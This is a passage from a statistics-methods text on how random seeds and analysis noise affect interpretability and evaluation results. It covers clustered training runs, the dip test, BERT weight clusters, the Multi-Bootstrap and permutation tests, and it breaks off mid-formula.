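Agreement between checkpoints of one run is weak evidence about the effect of seeds. Agreement between model sizes is more useful, because models of different sizes start from different random weights. If they all learn the same mechanism, it probably doesn't depend much on those weights. Disagreement between sizes is harder to interpret. In He and colleagues' tests of the Qwen2.5 model family, recalling a country's capital took exactly three heads in the model with 0.5 billion weights, two in the one with 1.5 billion and three in the one with 3 billion. Their statistical guarantee for each number covers only the choice of prompts. They tested one model per size, so the dip at 1.5 billion could come from the seed or from the 90% threshold.

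Sun and Toneva propose a way to check whether two models share a mechanism without first describing it. They make variants of each model by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave the mechanism unchanged. They then compare internal representations, allowing for any linear transformation between them. The pair scores 1 if a model's own variants are no closer to it than the other model is, and 0 if its variants are always closer.

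On indirect-object identification, the average scores within the two families were 0.73 and 0.92, compared with 0.13 between Pythia and GPT-2. The method still requires someone to find the circuit, so mistakes in finding it would affect the scores. These comparisons also had no seed baseline, so they don't show how pairs of models that differ only in seed usually score.

### Random variation in the analysis

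Changing the training seed changes the network, but many tools for studying networks also involve randomness. Running such a tool twice on the same weights can give different results. A researcher who analyses each network only once cannot distinguish this noise from a difference between the networks.

Automatic circuit discovery programs start from all the connections in a model and keep those that seem to matter for a set of example prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), cited in *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026), treated circuit discovery as a statistical estimation problem. In their experiments, paraphrasing the prompts could markedly change the circuit the programs found, even though the model and the behaviour stayed the same.

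Sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained on a model's internal activity, have the same problem. A sparse autoencoder learns a long list of features and describes the activity at each moment as a combination of a few of them. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something a person can recognize, such as a topic or a grammatical form. According to Biderman and colleagues, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that sparse autoencoders with different initial weights can learn different features. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), lists this instability among the method's failure modes. If someone trains one sparse autoencoder on each of two language models and finds a "deception" feature in only one, the other model may still represent deception just as clearly, and a sparse autoencoder with different initial weights might have found it.

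The result of a control experiment can also depend on the random draw. To check that certain attention heads in a one-billion-parameter Pythia model were special, *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) disabled the same number of randomly chosen heads in each layer. The first random set had an effect of 36%, while eight more sets averaged 8% and ranged from 0.65% to 28.3%. The paper recommends at least five random draws when a control has a large or unexpected effect, but considers one enough when the effect is small. One draw seems too few even then, because in this model a single draw could easily have given a small effect and missed the large ones.

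Anani and colleagues try to remove this instability by running circuit discovery many times on random subsets of the examples. They keep a component if nearly all the runs include it, exclude it if nearly all leave it out, and otherwise make no decision. If each example has probability $p_{\text{del}}$ of deletion and the required level of agreement is $\tau$, their guarantee covers up to $r$ changes to the examples:

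$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p_{\text{del}}} \right\rfloor$$

With 95% agreement and a 90% chance of deletion, $r$ is 5. Five changed examples can affect a run of the analysis only if at least one escapes deletion, which happens 41% of the time. A component that appeared in more than 95% of runs would therefore still appear in more than 54%. The guarantee applies to one fixed network, so even a perfectly certified circuit could look different after retraining.

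### Separating analysis noise from training variation

To separate the two sources of disagreement, a researcher can repeat the analysis several times within each training run. Each repeat should change whatever could have been different, such as the sample of prompts and the tool's random seed. Write $m_{ra}$ for the result of analysis $a$ on run $r$:

$$m_{ra} = \mu + t_r + e_{ra}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $t_r$ is the real difference between run $r$ and that average, and $e_{ra}$ is the noise in one analysis. The spread of results within each run gives an estimate of the analysis variance, $\hat\sigma_{\text{analysis}}^2$. If the researcher analyses every run $A$ times and takes the average $\bar m_r$ for each, the variance due to training is approximately

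$$\hat\sigma_{\text{train}}^2 = \operatorname{Var}(\bar m_r) - \frac{\hat\sigma_{\text{analysis}}^2}{A}$$

Suppose a researcher analyses each of many runs once and finds that circuit size has a standard deviation of 10 connections. Repeating the analysis on the same network gives a standard deviation of 8. The standard deviation due to training is then $\sqrt{10^2 - 8^2} = 6$ connections, so almost two-thirds of the variance came from the tool. Averaging four analyses per run would reduce the total standard deviation to about 7.2, but further analyses could not bring it below 6. Like Jordan's estimator, this estimator is rough when there are only a few runs.

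The same calculation suggests that the differences between the five Stanford models are real. He and colleagues tested every pair of heads, so their search had no randomness, but they used a sample of 2,048 prompt pairs. A sample of that size gives the best pair's success rate a standard deviation of about 0.5 points. Removing this sampling error from the observed standard deviation of 3.3 points across models leaves 3.2. Sampling error still matters near a threshold. The best pairs for seeds 49 and 343 scored 90.7% and 90.5%, so a new sample of prompts could easily have changed the circuit size at 90% from two heads to three.

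Repeating the analysis cannot reveal an error that the tool makes every time, or settle whether two different circuits work differently. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits for copying a sequence from earlier in the prompt, using five fixed Pythia models. They used common words for some circuits and rare words for others, and ran each extraction three times. The circuits for common and rare words contained different connections, but repeated extractions with the same kind of word also differed, so the differences may not mean that the model copies common and rare words in different ways.

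Bayat Makou and colleagues then tested each circuit on the other kinds of word. The connections that seemed specific to one kind generally helped with the others too. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most circuits achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The discovery program seems to have been selecting among several sets of connections that do the same job.

Researchers cannot reuse a list of connections in this way when comparing separately trained models, because heads with the same index may have different functions. They have to match heads by function and then check whether the same intervention has the same effect in both models. Models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint are probably easier to compare, since their heads start out identical.

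If such tests find no difference, the researcher also needs to know that they could have detected one. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained six small transformers on a task that required copying after one cue and recalling a memorized answer after another. Disabling components confirmed that copying and recall relied on different parts of each network, and the circuit analysis detected this difference. In the Pythia models, their transfer test had an 80% chance of detecting an accuracy advantage of 0.013 to 0.026 (on a scale from 0 to 1), depending on the model. The test could have missed a smaller specialization for common or rare words.

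## When runs fall into separate groups

Researchers often summarize a seed baseline by the mean and standard deviation of scores across runs. These describe the runs well if the scores gather around one value, but if the scores form two clusters, the mean may not be close to any run's score.

Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, trained RoBERTa-large, a close relative of BERT, 59 times to detect false answers to questions. Only the seed changed between runs, but it also determined which 2,000 training examples were drawn from a larger pool. Most runs scored about 0.97, where guessing scores 0.5, but 12 scored below 0.70, several of them close to guessing. The average was 0.884, although almost no run had that score. Another training procedure in the same study averaged 0.90, and none of its 59 runs fell below 0.70. The averages are almost the same even though the first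 procedure fails in about a fifth of its runs and the second rarely or never fails.

Also reporting the standard deviation doesn't help much when there are few runs. Five runs of the RoBERTa-large procedure have a 32% chance of including no failures, in which case the procedure would look excellent and very stable. Choi and colleagues tried a rule under which a procedure passes if its average minus two standard deviations is at least 0.70. Of their 36 procedures, 16 passed after five runs, but only 11 passed after all 59.

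### Frequency and strength

When runs form two clusters, a feature of training can change how often the property appears, how strong it is when it does appear, or both. Suppose a fraction $p$ of runs have the property and score $\mu_S$ on average, while the others score $\mu_F$. The average over all runs is

$$\mathbb{E}[m] = p\,\mu_S + (1-p)\,\mu_F$$

The table gives an invented example in which runs without the property score 0.

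| Training | Runs with the property | Average score of those runs | Average over all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 50% | 50 | 25 |
| Feature A added | 90% | 50 | 45 |
| Feature B added | 50% | 90 | 45 |

Features A and B both raise the average by 20 points, but A makes networks more likely to learn the property, whereas B strengthens it in networks that would learn it anyway. The averages alone don't show this difference.

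If runs without the property score the same in both conditions, the difference in averages splits exactly into a part for each kind of change. Write 1 for the condition with the feature and 0 for the condition without it:

$$\delta = (p_1 - p_0)\left(\frac{\mu_{S,1}+\mu_{S,0}}{2} - \mu_F\right) + \frac{p_1+p_0}{2}\,(\mu_{S,1}-\mu_{S,0})$$

The first term is the effect of the change in frequency and the second is the effect of the change in strength. For feature A the terms are 20 and 0, and for feature B they are 0 and 20.

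### Addition with 200 seeds per size

Some abilities seem to appear suddenly as language models get larger. One explanation is that a model must reach a certain size before it can learn the ability. Another is that all-or-nothing scoring creates the jump by giving no credit for partial progress. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) propose that the probability of learning the ability changes gradually with size, and that researchers see a jump because they usually train only one model per size.

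To test this, they trained small transformers from scratch to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then evaluated them on 40-digit numbers. An answer counted as correct only if every digit was right. They varied either the number of layers or the number of attention heads per layer, and trained 200 models with different seeds at each size.

At the smallest size, no run could handle the longer numbers. At many larger sizes, the runs split into a cluster with high accuracy and a cluster with low accuracy. Zhao and colleagues drew the usual graph of accuracy against size for one seed number at a time. Some seeds gave a steady improvement and others a sudden jump, although the training data and settings were the same. Sharing a seed number does not connect runs of different sizes, so each graph shows a series of unrelated draws. The line jumps when one draw comes from the low cluster and the next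 from the high one.

The most common score also jumped at a certain size. Zhao and colleagues counted a run as successful if its accuracy was above 20%, and found that the frequency of success and the average accuracy of successful runs both changed gradually through that jump. A rise in successes from 45% to 55% of runs, for example, would be enough to switch the most common outcome from failure to success. A researcher who trained one network on each side of such a jump could easily see a large difference in accuracy and conclude that the larger size had made the skill possible.

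The distribution itself changed suddenly only once, when highly successful runs first appeared at three layers or, in the other series, two heads per layer. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this is the minimum capacity for the task. The change came at a smaller size than the jump in the most common score, so a researcher with one run per size would probably place the minimum too high. Even 200 failed runs cannot prove that a smaller network cannot learn the task, since a success rate of 1% would produce no successes in 200 runs about 13% of the time.

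### When the average falls but successful runs improve

On a second task, the frequency and strength of success moved in opposite directions. Zhao and colleagues trained networks to count from one number to another in sequences of up to 30 numbers, using 250 seeds per network size, and tested them on sequences of 60. As they widened four-layer networks, average accuracy fell over part of the range of widths and then rose again. But among runs with at least 50% accuracy, the average improved with every increase in width. The fall came entirely from a drop in the frequency of success. Whether wider networks count better or worse over that part of the range therefore depends on whether the claim is about all runs or only the successful ones.

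Comparing only successful runs can mislead, because different kinds of runs may succeed in each condition. Suppose a new dataset raises the success rate from 20% to 60%. Many of the additional successful runs may only just pass, so the average strength among successful runs could fall even if the new data made no run worse. A difference in strength is easiest to interpret when the two conditions have similar success rates.

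### Clusters that come from the scoring

All-or-nothing scoring can exaggerate the difference between runs. If a model gets each digit right independently with 95% probability, it gets a whole 40-digit answer right 13% of the time. At 99% per digit, it gets the whole answer right 67% of the time. Two runs with similar per-digit accuracy can therefore have very different scores.

Zhao and colleagues checked for this with a continuous measure, the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct token. For each addition problem, they took the highest loss on any token of the answer, so that one badly wrong digit still counted, and averaged this over the problems. The runs still formed clusters. The evidence was weaker in the counting task, because the failed runs spread into a wide, low hump when measured by loss.

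### Exam questions and partly reset language models

Training a large language model from scratch hundreds of times is too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-0.5B, a pretrained model with half a billion weights. They gave its last attention layer and its output layer new random weights, then trained the whole model further on mixtures of news text and MMLU exam questions. They repeated this with 80 random resets for each mixture.

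| Share of MMLU questions in the training data | Accuracy on MMLU over 80 resets |
|---|---|
| 5% | Near 0% in most runs |
| 10% | One cluster near 0%, another at 25% or higher |
| Over 20% | All runs around or above 25% |

Guessing among four options would score 25%, so a model near 0% is failing to respond in the multiple-choice format. The two clusters therefore differ largely in whether a run learned the format, although runs well above 25% must also have recovered some knowledge. Showing that MMLU data teaches the exam subjects would require a different measurement.

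Zhao and colleagues also trained the version with 1.5 billion weights on the 10% mixture, and its runs all scored around or above 25%. The frequency of success therefore depends on both the data and the size of the model. (The main text gives 80 resets for the larger model, while an appendix gives 20.)

The clusters at 10% remained when the researchers measured loss on the exam questions instead of accuracy. At 5%, runs that all had accuracy near zero still formed clusters when measured by loss. Loss on the training text formed a single smooth peak across the 80 runs, so a researcher who monitored only training loss would not have seen the runs splitting.

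This experiment measures how reliably a damaged model relearns a skill. In all 80 runs, the rest of the weights came from a single pretrained model that had already learned to answer such questions. Separately pretrained models might split in different proportions, at a different share of MMLU data, or not at all.

Some similar evidence comes from full pretraining. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether Pythia models could continue a sequence that had begun to repeat, using ten separately pretrained models at each of five sizes. Some seeds never learned to do this at the smaller sizes, but all ten did at 160 million and 410 million weights. The main test used a single prompt that a model either passed or failed, so it shows that success becomes more frequent with size but cannot show whether graded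 scores form clusters.

Baherwani and colleagues also suggest why runs might split. Within a run, the probability of the correct answer stayed very low and then rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints, as several attention heads learned which positions to attend to. Copying those attention patterns into the earlier checkpoint recovered most of the skill. The jump came at a different step in each run. If a skill arrives suddenly and at a random time, then at any stopping point some runs will have it and others won't, with few in between. The share of runs that succeed then depends partly on how long training lasts, so data that only speeds up learning could appear to make the skill possible.

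### The dip test

Zhao and colleagues tested the two clusters at 10% MMLU data with the dip test, which Hartigan and Hartigan (1985) introduced in *The Dip Test of Unimodality*. The test starts from a curve, $F_n(x)$, that gives the fraction of runs scoring $x$ or less. If the scores come from a distribution with a single peak, this curve gets steeper up to the peak and flatter after it. With two clusters, it climbs through the first, levels off in the gap and climbs again. The dip is the distance between the observed curve and the closest curve $G$ that has only one peak:

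$$D_n = \min_{G\ \text{unimodal}}\ \max_x\ |F_n(x) - G(x)|$$

The test calculates a p-value by comparing the dip with the dips of random samples of the same size from a uniform distribution, in which every score in a range is equally likely. Hartigan and Hartigan chose the uniform distribution because, in large samples, it is the single-peaked distribution hardest to tell from one with several peaks. For the loss of the 80 Qwen runs, the p-value was below 0.001, so a single-peaked distribution explains the losses very poorly.

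A small p-value means the distribution has at least two peaks, according to *Hartigans' Dip Test for Unimodality*, the R manual page for a common implementation of the test. The p-value doesn't show how many peaks there are or which runs belong to each peak.

A large p-value is much weaker evidence than a small one. In one example from his manual, Maechler draws 50 values from each of two bell curves whose centres are three standard deviations apart. The combined distribution has two peaks, but the test usually fails to detect them. A researcher with 100 runs could therefore miss two overlapping clusters, and most researchers have far fewer runs.

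*Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026), a study of agents trained by reinforcement learning (learning from rewards), applies the dip test to ten seeds. On the hardest task, four runs clustered near 0.09 and six near 0.80. The test gave a p-value of 0.07, which the paper treats as a rejection of a single peak, though it is above the usual cutoff of 0.05. A separate comparison of statistical models favoured two clusters over one. The wide gap is good reason to suspect two clusters, and with so few runs the p-value adds little to a plot of the scores.

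### Clusters of weights among the BERT models

McCoy and colleagues' 100 fine-tuned BERT models were almost equally accurate on MNLI but differed widely on HANS, which tests whether a model relies on shortcuts. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022), Juneja, Bansal and colleagues asked whether those differences correspond to separate groups of weights.

Like Frankle and colleagues, they looked for barriers by blending the weights of two models, $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$:

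$$\theta_\alpha = \alpha\theta_A + (1-\alpha)\theta_B, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

They measured the loss $L$ of each blend on ordinary MNLI examples. The height of the barrier between the models is the most that a blend's loss rises above a straight line between the losses of the two originals:

$$B(\theta_A, \theta_B) = \max_\alpha\Big[L(\theta_\alpha) - \big(\alpha L(\theta_A) + (1-\alpha)L(\theta_B)\big)\Big]$$

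They first compared the five models that did best and the five that did worst on the lexical-overlap part of HANS, where the shortcut is to ignore word order. Loss stayed low when they blended models from the same group but rose to a barrier when they blended models from different groups. They then compared all 100 models using the convexity gap, which is the largest barrier between any two points on the line from one model to the other. This measure can detect a bump partway along the line even when the loss there is lower than that of both original models. An algorithm used the gap to sort the models into two clusters.

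| | Larger cluster (88 models) | Smaller cluster (12 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy on MNLI | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| Average accuracy on HANS lexical overlap | 30.1% | 9.6% |
| Standard deviation on HANS lexical overlap | 11.0 points | 3.3 points |

Juneja and colleagues describe models in the smaller cluster as treating a sentence as an unordered bag of words. Models in the larger cluster seem more sensitive to sentence structure, but they also tend to use a structural shortcut, assuming that a sentence implies any phrase that forms a grammatical unit within it. The clustering used no HANS examples, so this difference in behaviour did not define the clusters.

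The match between weights and behaviour is far from complete. If a fraction $p$ of runs belong to one of two clusters, the variance between runs has two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(m) = \underbrace{p\,\sigma_1^2 + (1-p)\,\sigma_2^2}_{\text{within clusters}} + \underbrace{p(1-p)(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2}_{\text{between clusters}}$$

The total standard deviation, calculated from the figures in the table, is 12.3 points, in line with the spread McCoy and colleagues reported. Only about 29% of the variance comes from the difference between clusters, and almost all the rest comes from variation within the larger cluster. Juneja and colleagues also note that cluster membership is a matter of degree, because models near the boundary behave a little like those on the other side.

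The clusters may partly reflect general quality. They differ by half a point on MNLI, which is 2.5 times the standard deviation within a cluster, compared with 1.9 times for the difference on HANS. Juneja and colleagues reply that the clusters overlap less on HANS, and that models that resist the grammatical-unit shortcut tend to do worse on MNLI, so the models can't be placed on a single scale from good to bad.

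A barrier also doesn't prove that two networks work differently. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) describes changes to a transformer's weights that leave its function the same, and reports that allowing for them can shrink or remove a barrier. Juneja and colleagues tried to match up the neurons of different models and found them already aligned, as one would expect from copies of the same checkpoint. On two other BERT tasks, Kwok and colleagues found that higher barriers went with larger differences in internal representations, which they interpret as real differences in function.

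Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, confirmed the difference by another method. They took every pair among the ten best and ten worst BERT models on HANS lexical overlap, joined the early layers of one to the later layers of the other, and measured the combination's accuracy on MNLI. Joining models from the same group barely reduced accuracy at any depth. Joining models from different groups also reduced it little when the join was in the early layers, but accuracy dropped significantly once more than three-quarters of the layers came from the first model. The two groups therefore seem to process sentences in compatible ways until the last few layers.

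Brown and colleagues chose models from the extremes, so their result cannot show that the models form two groups. The tallest and shortest people in a crowd also differ clearly, even though the distribution of heights has a single peak. The evidence for groups is the pattern of barriers among all 100 models, but the clustering algorithm would have returned two clusters from any data.

The clusters also depend on the training procedure. They were no longer evident when Juneja and colleagues trained the new final layer by itself before fine-tuning the rest of BERT. RoBERTa models also showed no clear clusters.

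### Reporting frequency and strength separately

The researcher should fix the measure, the threshold for success and the number of runs before training, as Choi and colleagues require in their procedure. Some tasks have a natural threshold, such as the score from guessing or the midpoint between the scores that two competing rules would produce. For other tasks, a few pilot runs can show where the gap between groups lies, as long as the final count excludes them.

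It's best to plot every run in each condition as a separate dot, because a histogram can hide or create a gap depending on the width of its bars. If the plot is unclear and there are dozens of runs, the dip test may help. The researcher should also check whether the clusters remain under a continuous measure.

If the scores form two clusters, the report should give the number of successful runs out of the total for each condition, then the average and spread within each group. For example, 47 of 59 RoBERTa-large runs succeeded, most of them scoring near 0.97, and the failed runs averaged roughly 0.55. If the scores form a single peak, splitting them at a threshold discards information, so the average and standard deviation are better.

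If runs fall into separate groups, moving the threshold within the gap between them should hardly change the number of runs on each side. If the number changes a lot, many runs lie near the threshold, and the reported frequency depends on an arbitrary choice of threshold. Choi and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B to write answers to questions, and 7 of 59 runs scored below 0.70. The average score was only 0.75, so the runs were generally not far above that threshold. The procedure met the researchers' standard for reliability with a threshold of 0.50 but not with one of 0.70.

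The tally must include failed runs, even those a researcher would normally discard and restart with a new seed. In the counting task, a researcher who discarded them would have found that wider networks always did better, and would have missed that over part of the range of widths, wider networks learned the task less often.

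## Testing a difference between two training conditions

To test whether two training conditions differ, a researcher trains several runs in each condition, scores them all on the same test and compares the averages. The result depends partly on chance, because other seeds would have produced different runs and another test of the same kind would have contained different items (questions, sentences or images).

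### The variance of an average score

Suppose $R$ runs each answer the same $N$ items. Write the score of run $r$ on item $i$ as

$$x_{ri} = \mu + a_r + b_i + e_{ri}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $a_r$ is how far run $r$ is above or below it, and $b_i$ is how easy item $i$ is. The last term, called the interaction, covers whatever is particular to one run on one item, such as a good run's failure on an easy question. If these terms vary independently, the variance of the average score is

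$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar x) = \frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{R} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{item}}^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{int}}^2}{RN}$$

*The Pigeonhole Bootstrap* (Owen, 2007) derives a more general version that allows for missing answers. Adding items reduces the second and third terms but not the first, so a longer test can't make up for too few runs.

A common mistake is to treat every answer from every run as an independent observation, which divides all three variances by $RN$. Suppose ten runs answer 1,000 questions with an average accuracy of 70%. The standard deviation is 3 points for runs and 30 points for questions, which leaves about 34.5 points for the interaction. The formula then gives the average a standard error of 1.4 points, whereas treating the 10,000 answers as independent gives 0.5.

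In a contrast, both conditions answer the same questions, so differences in difficulty cancel. What remains of the item term is $\sigma_{\text{effect}}$, the standard deviation of the feature's effect from one item to another. With $R$ runs in each condition,

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\delta) = \frac{2\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{R} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{effect}}^2}{N} + \frac{2\sigma_{\text{int}}^2}{RN}$$

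If the feature has no effect on any question, the difference in the example has a standard error of 1.4 points. A researcher who treated every answer as independent would calculate a standard error of 0.65 points, and would find a significant difference 37% of the time instead of 5%. With 10,000 questions, the researcher would find one 77% of the time, because adding questions shrinks the calculated standard error but hardly changes the true one.

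### The Multi-Bootstrap

Using the formula directly requires an estimate of each variance. Sellam and colleagues avoid this with a method they call the Multi-Bootstrap. A bootstrap treats the observed sample as a stand-in for the population and draws new samples from it to see how much a result would vary. The Multi-Bootstrap draws both runs and items:

1. Put the answers in a table for each condition, with a column for each run and a row for each item.
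2. Draw runs at random, returning each one before the next draw, until there are as many as before. Some runs will appear more than once and others not at all.
3. Draw items in the same way.
4. Score each drawn run on the drawn items, average over the runs and calculate the difference between the conditions.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, typically 1,000 times.

The number of times an answer appears in the new sample is the number of times its run was drawn multiplied by the number of times its item was drawn. *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018) applies the same idea to people responding to words. In its example, a participant is drawn twice and a word three times, so that participant's response to that word appears six times.

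The middle 95% of the resampled differences gives a confidence interval. The p-value is the share of resampled differences opposite to the direction the researcher expected, such as increases when the researcher expected a decrease. This p-value is one-sided, so testing for a difference in either direction would roughly double it. Sellam and colleagues prove that the method works for averages over items and conjecture that it also works for other common measures.

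Owen cites Peter McCullagh's proof that no bootstrap gives exactly the right variance for such a table. For a table without gaps, Owen's formulas imply that resampling runs and items separately roughly triples the interaction term, which makes the test slightly too cautious. But the run term is multiplied by $(R-1)/R$, where $R$ is the number of runs, so it is 4% too small with 25 runs and a third too small with three.

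One of Sellam and colleagues' comparisons has this weakness. They tested five BERT models after one million training steps and again after two million. Average accuracy on MNLI rose from 83.7% to 84.4% (p < 0.001). If all five models improved, the average improvement is positive in every resample of the models, so only resampling the test sentences could make it negative. But if each model were equally likely to get better or worse, all five would improve about 3% of the time.

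### Paired, unpaired and single-model comparisons

In a paired design, each run in one condition has a partner in the other that started from the same checkpoint, so step 2 must draw whole pairs. In an unpaired design, step 2 draws runs separately for each condition. Both designs use the same drawn items for the two conditions.

Du (2025), in *When +1% Is Not Enough*, gives the reason for pairing. If $X$ and $Y$ are the scores of two partners, then

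$$\operatorname{Var}(X-Y) = \operatorname{Var}(X) + \operatorname{Var}(Y) - 2\operatorname{Cov}(X,Y)$$

When both scores have variance $\sigma^2$ and their correlation is $\rho$, the variance of their difference is $2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$. Pairing therefore doesn't reduce the variance if the scores are uncorrelated, but a correlation of 0.8 reduces it by four-fifths, which is equivalent to having five times as many unpaired runs.

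Du expects a positive correlation because some train/test splits are easier for both models. But his experiments keep the split fixed, and the models in each pair are matched only by seed, which may not make their scores similar. Pairing is better justified in *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026), which compares learning algorithms over 50 seeds. Each seed produces a new split, which both algorithms use.

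Sometimes one side of the comparison is a single existing model. Sellam and colleagues compared their 25 models with the original BERT on SQuAD 2.0, a reading comprehension test. Their models scored higher by 1.9 to 2.9 points (95% confidence interval, p < 0.001). This shows that their procedure produces models that do better, on average, than that one model. They introduce the test as a comparison of two procedures, but with only one original BERT, they cannot estimate how much the results of its procedure vary.

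Ranking the models gives a rough check for a difference between training procedures. All 25 new models beat the original BERT on SQuAD. If all 26 had come from the same procedure, the original would have had a 2 in 26 chance, or about 8%, of ranking first or last. The original also beat all 25 on another of the ten tests, so it may differ systematically from the new models, but its rank on a single test is weak evidence of this.

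### Gender bias in 25 BERT models

Sellam and colleagues used the Multi-Bootstrap to test whether counterfactual data augmentation reduces gender bias. This method randomly swaps gendered pronouns like "he" and "she" in the pretraining text to weaken the link between gender and words such as "doctor" or "nurse".

The bias test, Winogender, has 720 sentences about people in 60 occupations. A small classifier that takes its input from BERT decides whom the pronoun in each sentence refers to. For each occupation, the researchers calculated how much the classifier's decisions differed between male and female pronouns. They then correlated those 60 values with US statistics on the share of men and women in each occupation. A correlation of zero means the classifier's decisions don't follow the gender balance of real occupations.

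The 25 models had similar accuracy, 62.6% on average with a spread of 1.2 points, but their bias correlations ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7. After each model trained for another 50,000 steps (2.5% of the original training) on the altered text, the average correlation fell from 0.423 to 0.261, and the paired Multi-Bootstrap gave a p-value of 0.001.

Comparing only one model per condition could easily have given a different answer. The researchers compared two of the original models, which differed only in pretraining seed, using 25 classifiers for each. The models' bias correlations were 0.368 and 0.571, a difference of 0.203, which is larger than the average effect of the altered text.

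The paired result doesn't completely isolate the effect of the swapped pronouns, because the altered models also had more training. Training a third set of models for the same extra steps on unaltered text would separate the two effects.

#### Several classifiers for each model

Each BERT model had five classifiers, trained with different seeds. Because those five share a pretraining run, the Multi-Bootstrap draws pretraining seeds and averages over all five classifiers for each one.

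When Sellam and colleagues averaged the five classifiers' scores for each BERT model, the averages had a standard deviation of 0.11. When they instead averaged random sets of five scores, ignoring the pretraining seed, the standard deviation was only 0.05. Most of the variation therefore came from pretraining.

Pretraining seeds also affected results on HANS, the test of shortcuts on which McCoy and colleagues' fine-tuned models varied widely. Two models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint agreed on 88.3% of the sentence pairs where the shortcuts fail, compared with 81.9% for models from different pretraining seeds. This supports McCoy and colleagues' suspicion that repeating the pretraining would increase the variation.

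#### What the 60 occupations add

The researchers also trained 25 new models on the altered text from the beginning, to see whether this reduced bias more than the short extra training did. The new models had no partners, so the comparison was unpaired. The average correlations were 0.192 for full training and 0.256 for extra training. (The second figure differs slightly from the 0.261 above, presumably because each analysis averages over its own resamples.)

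| What the bootstrap draws | Difference in bias correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds and occupations | −0.064 | 0.132 |
| Seeds only | −0.070 | 0.005 |
| Occupations only | −0.067 | 0.053 |

If the resampled differences roughly follow a bell curve, the p-values correspond to standard errors of about 0.057, 0.027 and 0.041. The choice of occupations therefore causes more uncertainty than the choice of seeds. Even with unlimited seeds, the p-value would probably stay near 0.05 unless the estimated difference changed. The researchers would need more occupations to learn whether full training helps.

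The p-value of 0.005 is still valid for the narrower claim that full training lowers the correlation on these 60 occupations. For a claim about gender bias in general, the occupations are a sample, and a different 60 might show no difference. Resampling also can't correct for a list that leaves out whole kinds of work.

Drawing occupations instead of sentences also matters because each occupation has 12 sentences, and a model that treats nurses as female will probably do so in most of the sentences about nurses. The 720 sentences are therefore not 720 independent items. The researchers drew single sentences when they tested accuracy, which probably led them to underestimate the uncertainty, but they still found no significant difference.

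### Permutation tests for a few runs

With few runs, a permutation test is safer than a bootstrap. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, trace the idea to the statistician R. A. Fisher in 1935. The researcher reduces each run to one score, its average over the test. If the feature has no effect, every arrangement of the labels "with" and "without" among the runs is equally likely. The researcher calculates the difference between the two groups for every arrangement. The p-value is the share of arrangements, including the real one, that give a difference at least as large as the observed one.

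For example, there are 252 ways to split ten scores into two groups of five. If all five runs with the feature score higher than all five without it, only the actual split and the same split with the groups swapped give a difference that large, so the p-value is 2/252, or about 0.008.

When runs are paired, a permutation test can swap the condition labels only within a pair. Each swap reverses the sign of that pair's difference, so the researcher tries every combination of signs. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) compares ways of training language agents. It averages over the questions to get one difference for each of eight paired seeds, then tries all 256 combinations.

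The number of possible arrangements limits how small the p-value can be:

| Runs per condition | Smallest two-sided p-value, unpaired | Smallest two-sided p-value, paired |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.029 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.008 | 0.0625 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 0.0002 | 0.008 |

*Training Non-Differentiable Networks via Optimal Transport* (2026) notes that the five pairs in its own experiments can't reach the usual significance threshold of 0.05, even if every difference has the same sign. Treating runs as pairs when they share only a seed number therefore makes a difference much harder to detect and may bring no benefit.

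With three pairs, a paired permutation test cannot find a significant difference, however large the effect. This limit explains the main result of Du's study, which compared small changes to image and text classifiers using three seeds per condition. For one change to a news classifier, an ordinary unpaired t-test gave a p-value of 0.003, while the paired permutation test gave 0.24. Du concludes that the t-test is too optimistic, but the study doesn't measure how often the t-test finds a difference when there is none. Its only comparisons without a real change used identical models with identical seeds, so the differences were exactly zero.

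When the arrangements are too numerous to list, a program draws $m$ of them at random and counts the $b$ that match or exceed the observed difference. Many programs report $b/m$, which can be zero. Phipson and Smyth recommend

$$p = \frac{b+1}{m+1}$$

because the real arrangement is always one of the possibilities. The correction matters most when a researcher runs many tests. In their example, 1,000 random arrangements for each of 30,000 genes would give about 30 p-values of exactly zero even if no gene had any effect, and no later correction for multiple tests could remove them. Someone who compares thousands of neurons or features between two sets of networks has the same problem.

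A permutation test assumes that, without an effect, both conditions would have the same distribution of scores. A small p-value could therefore come from a difference in spread, especially if one condition has more runs. Because each run contributes a single score on a fixed test, the result applies only to that test's items, as with a bootstrap that resamples only seeds. If there are few ways to rearrange the runs between conditions, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) suggests setting a minimum effect size in advance and using the p-value only as supporting evidence.

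### Testing a difference in frequency

When runs either have the property or lack it, or fall into clusters, the researcher can test whether the frequency differs. Fisher's exact test is a permutation test for this case. Suppose $K$ runs have the property in total, and the conditions contain $n_1$ and $n_0$ runs. If the feature has no effect, the probability that exactly $k$ of the $K$ runs are in the first condition is

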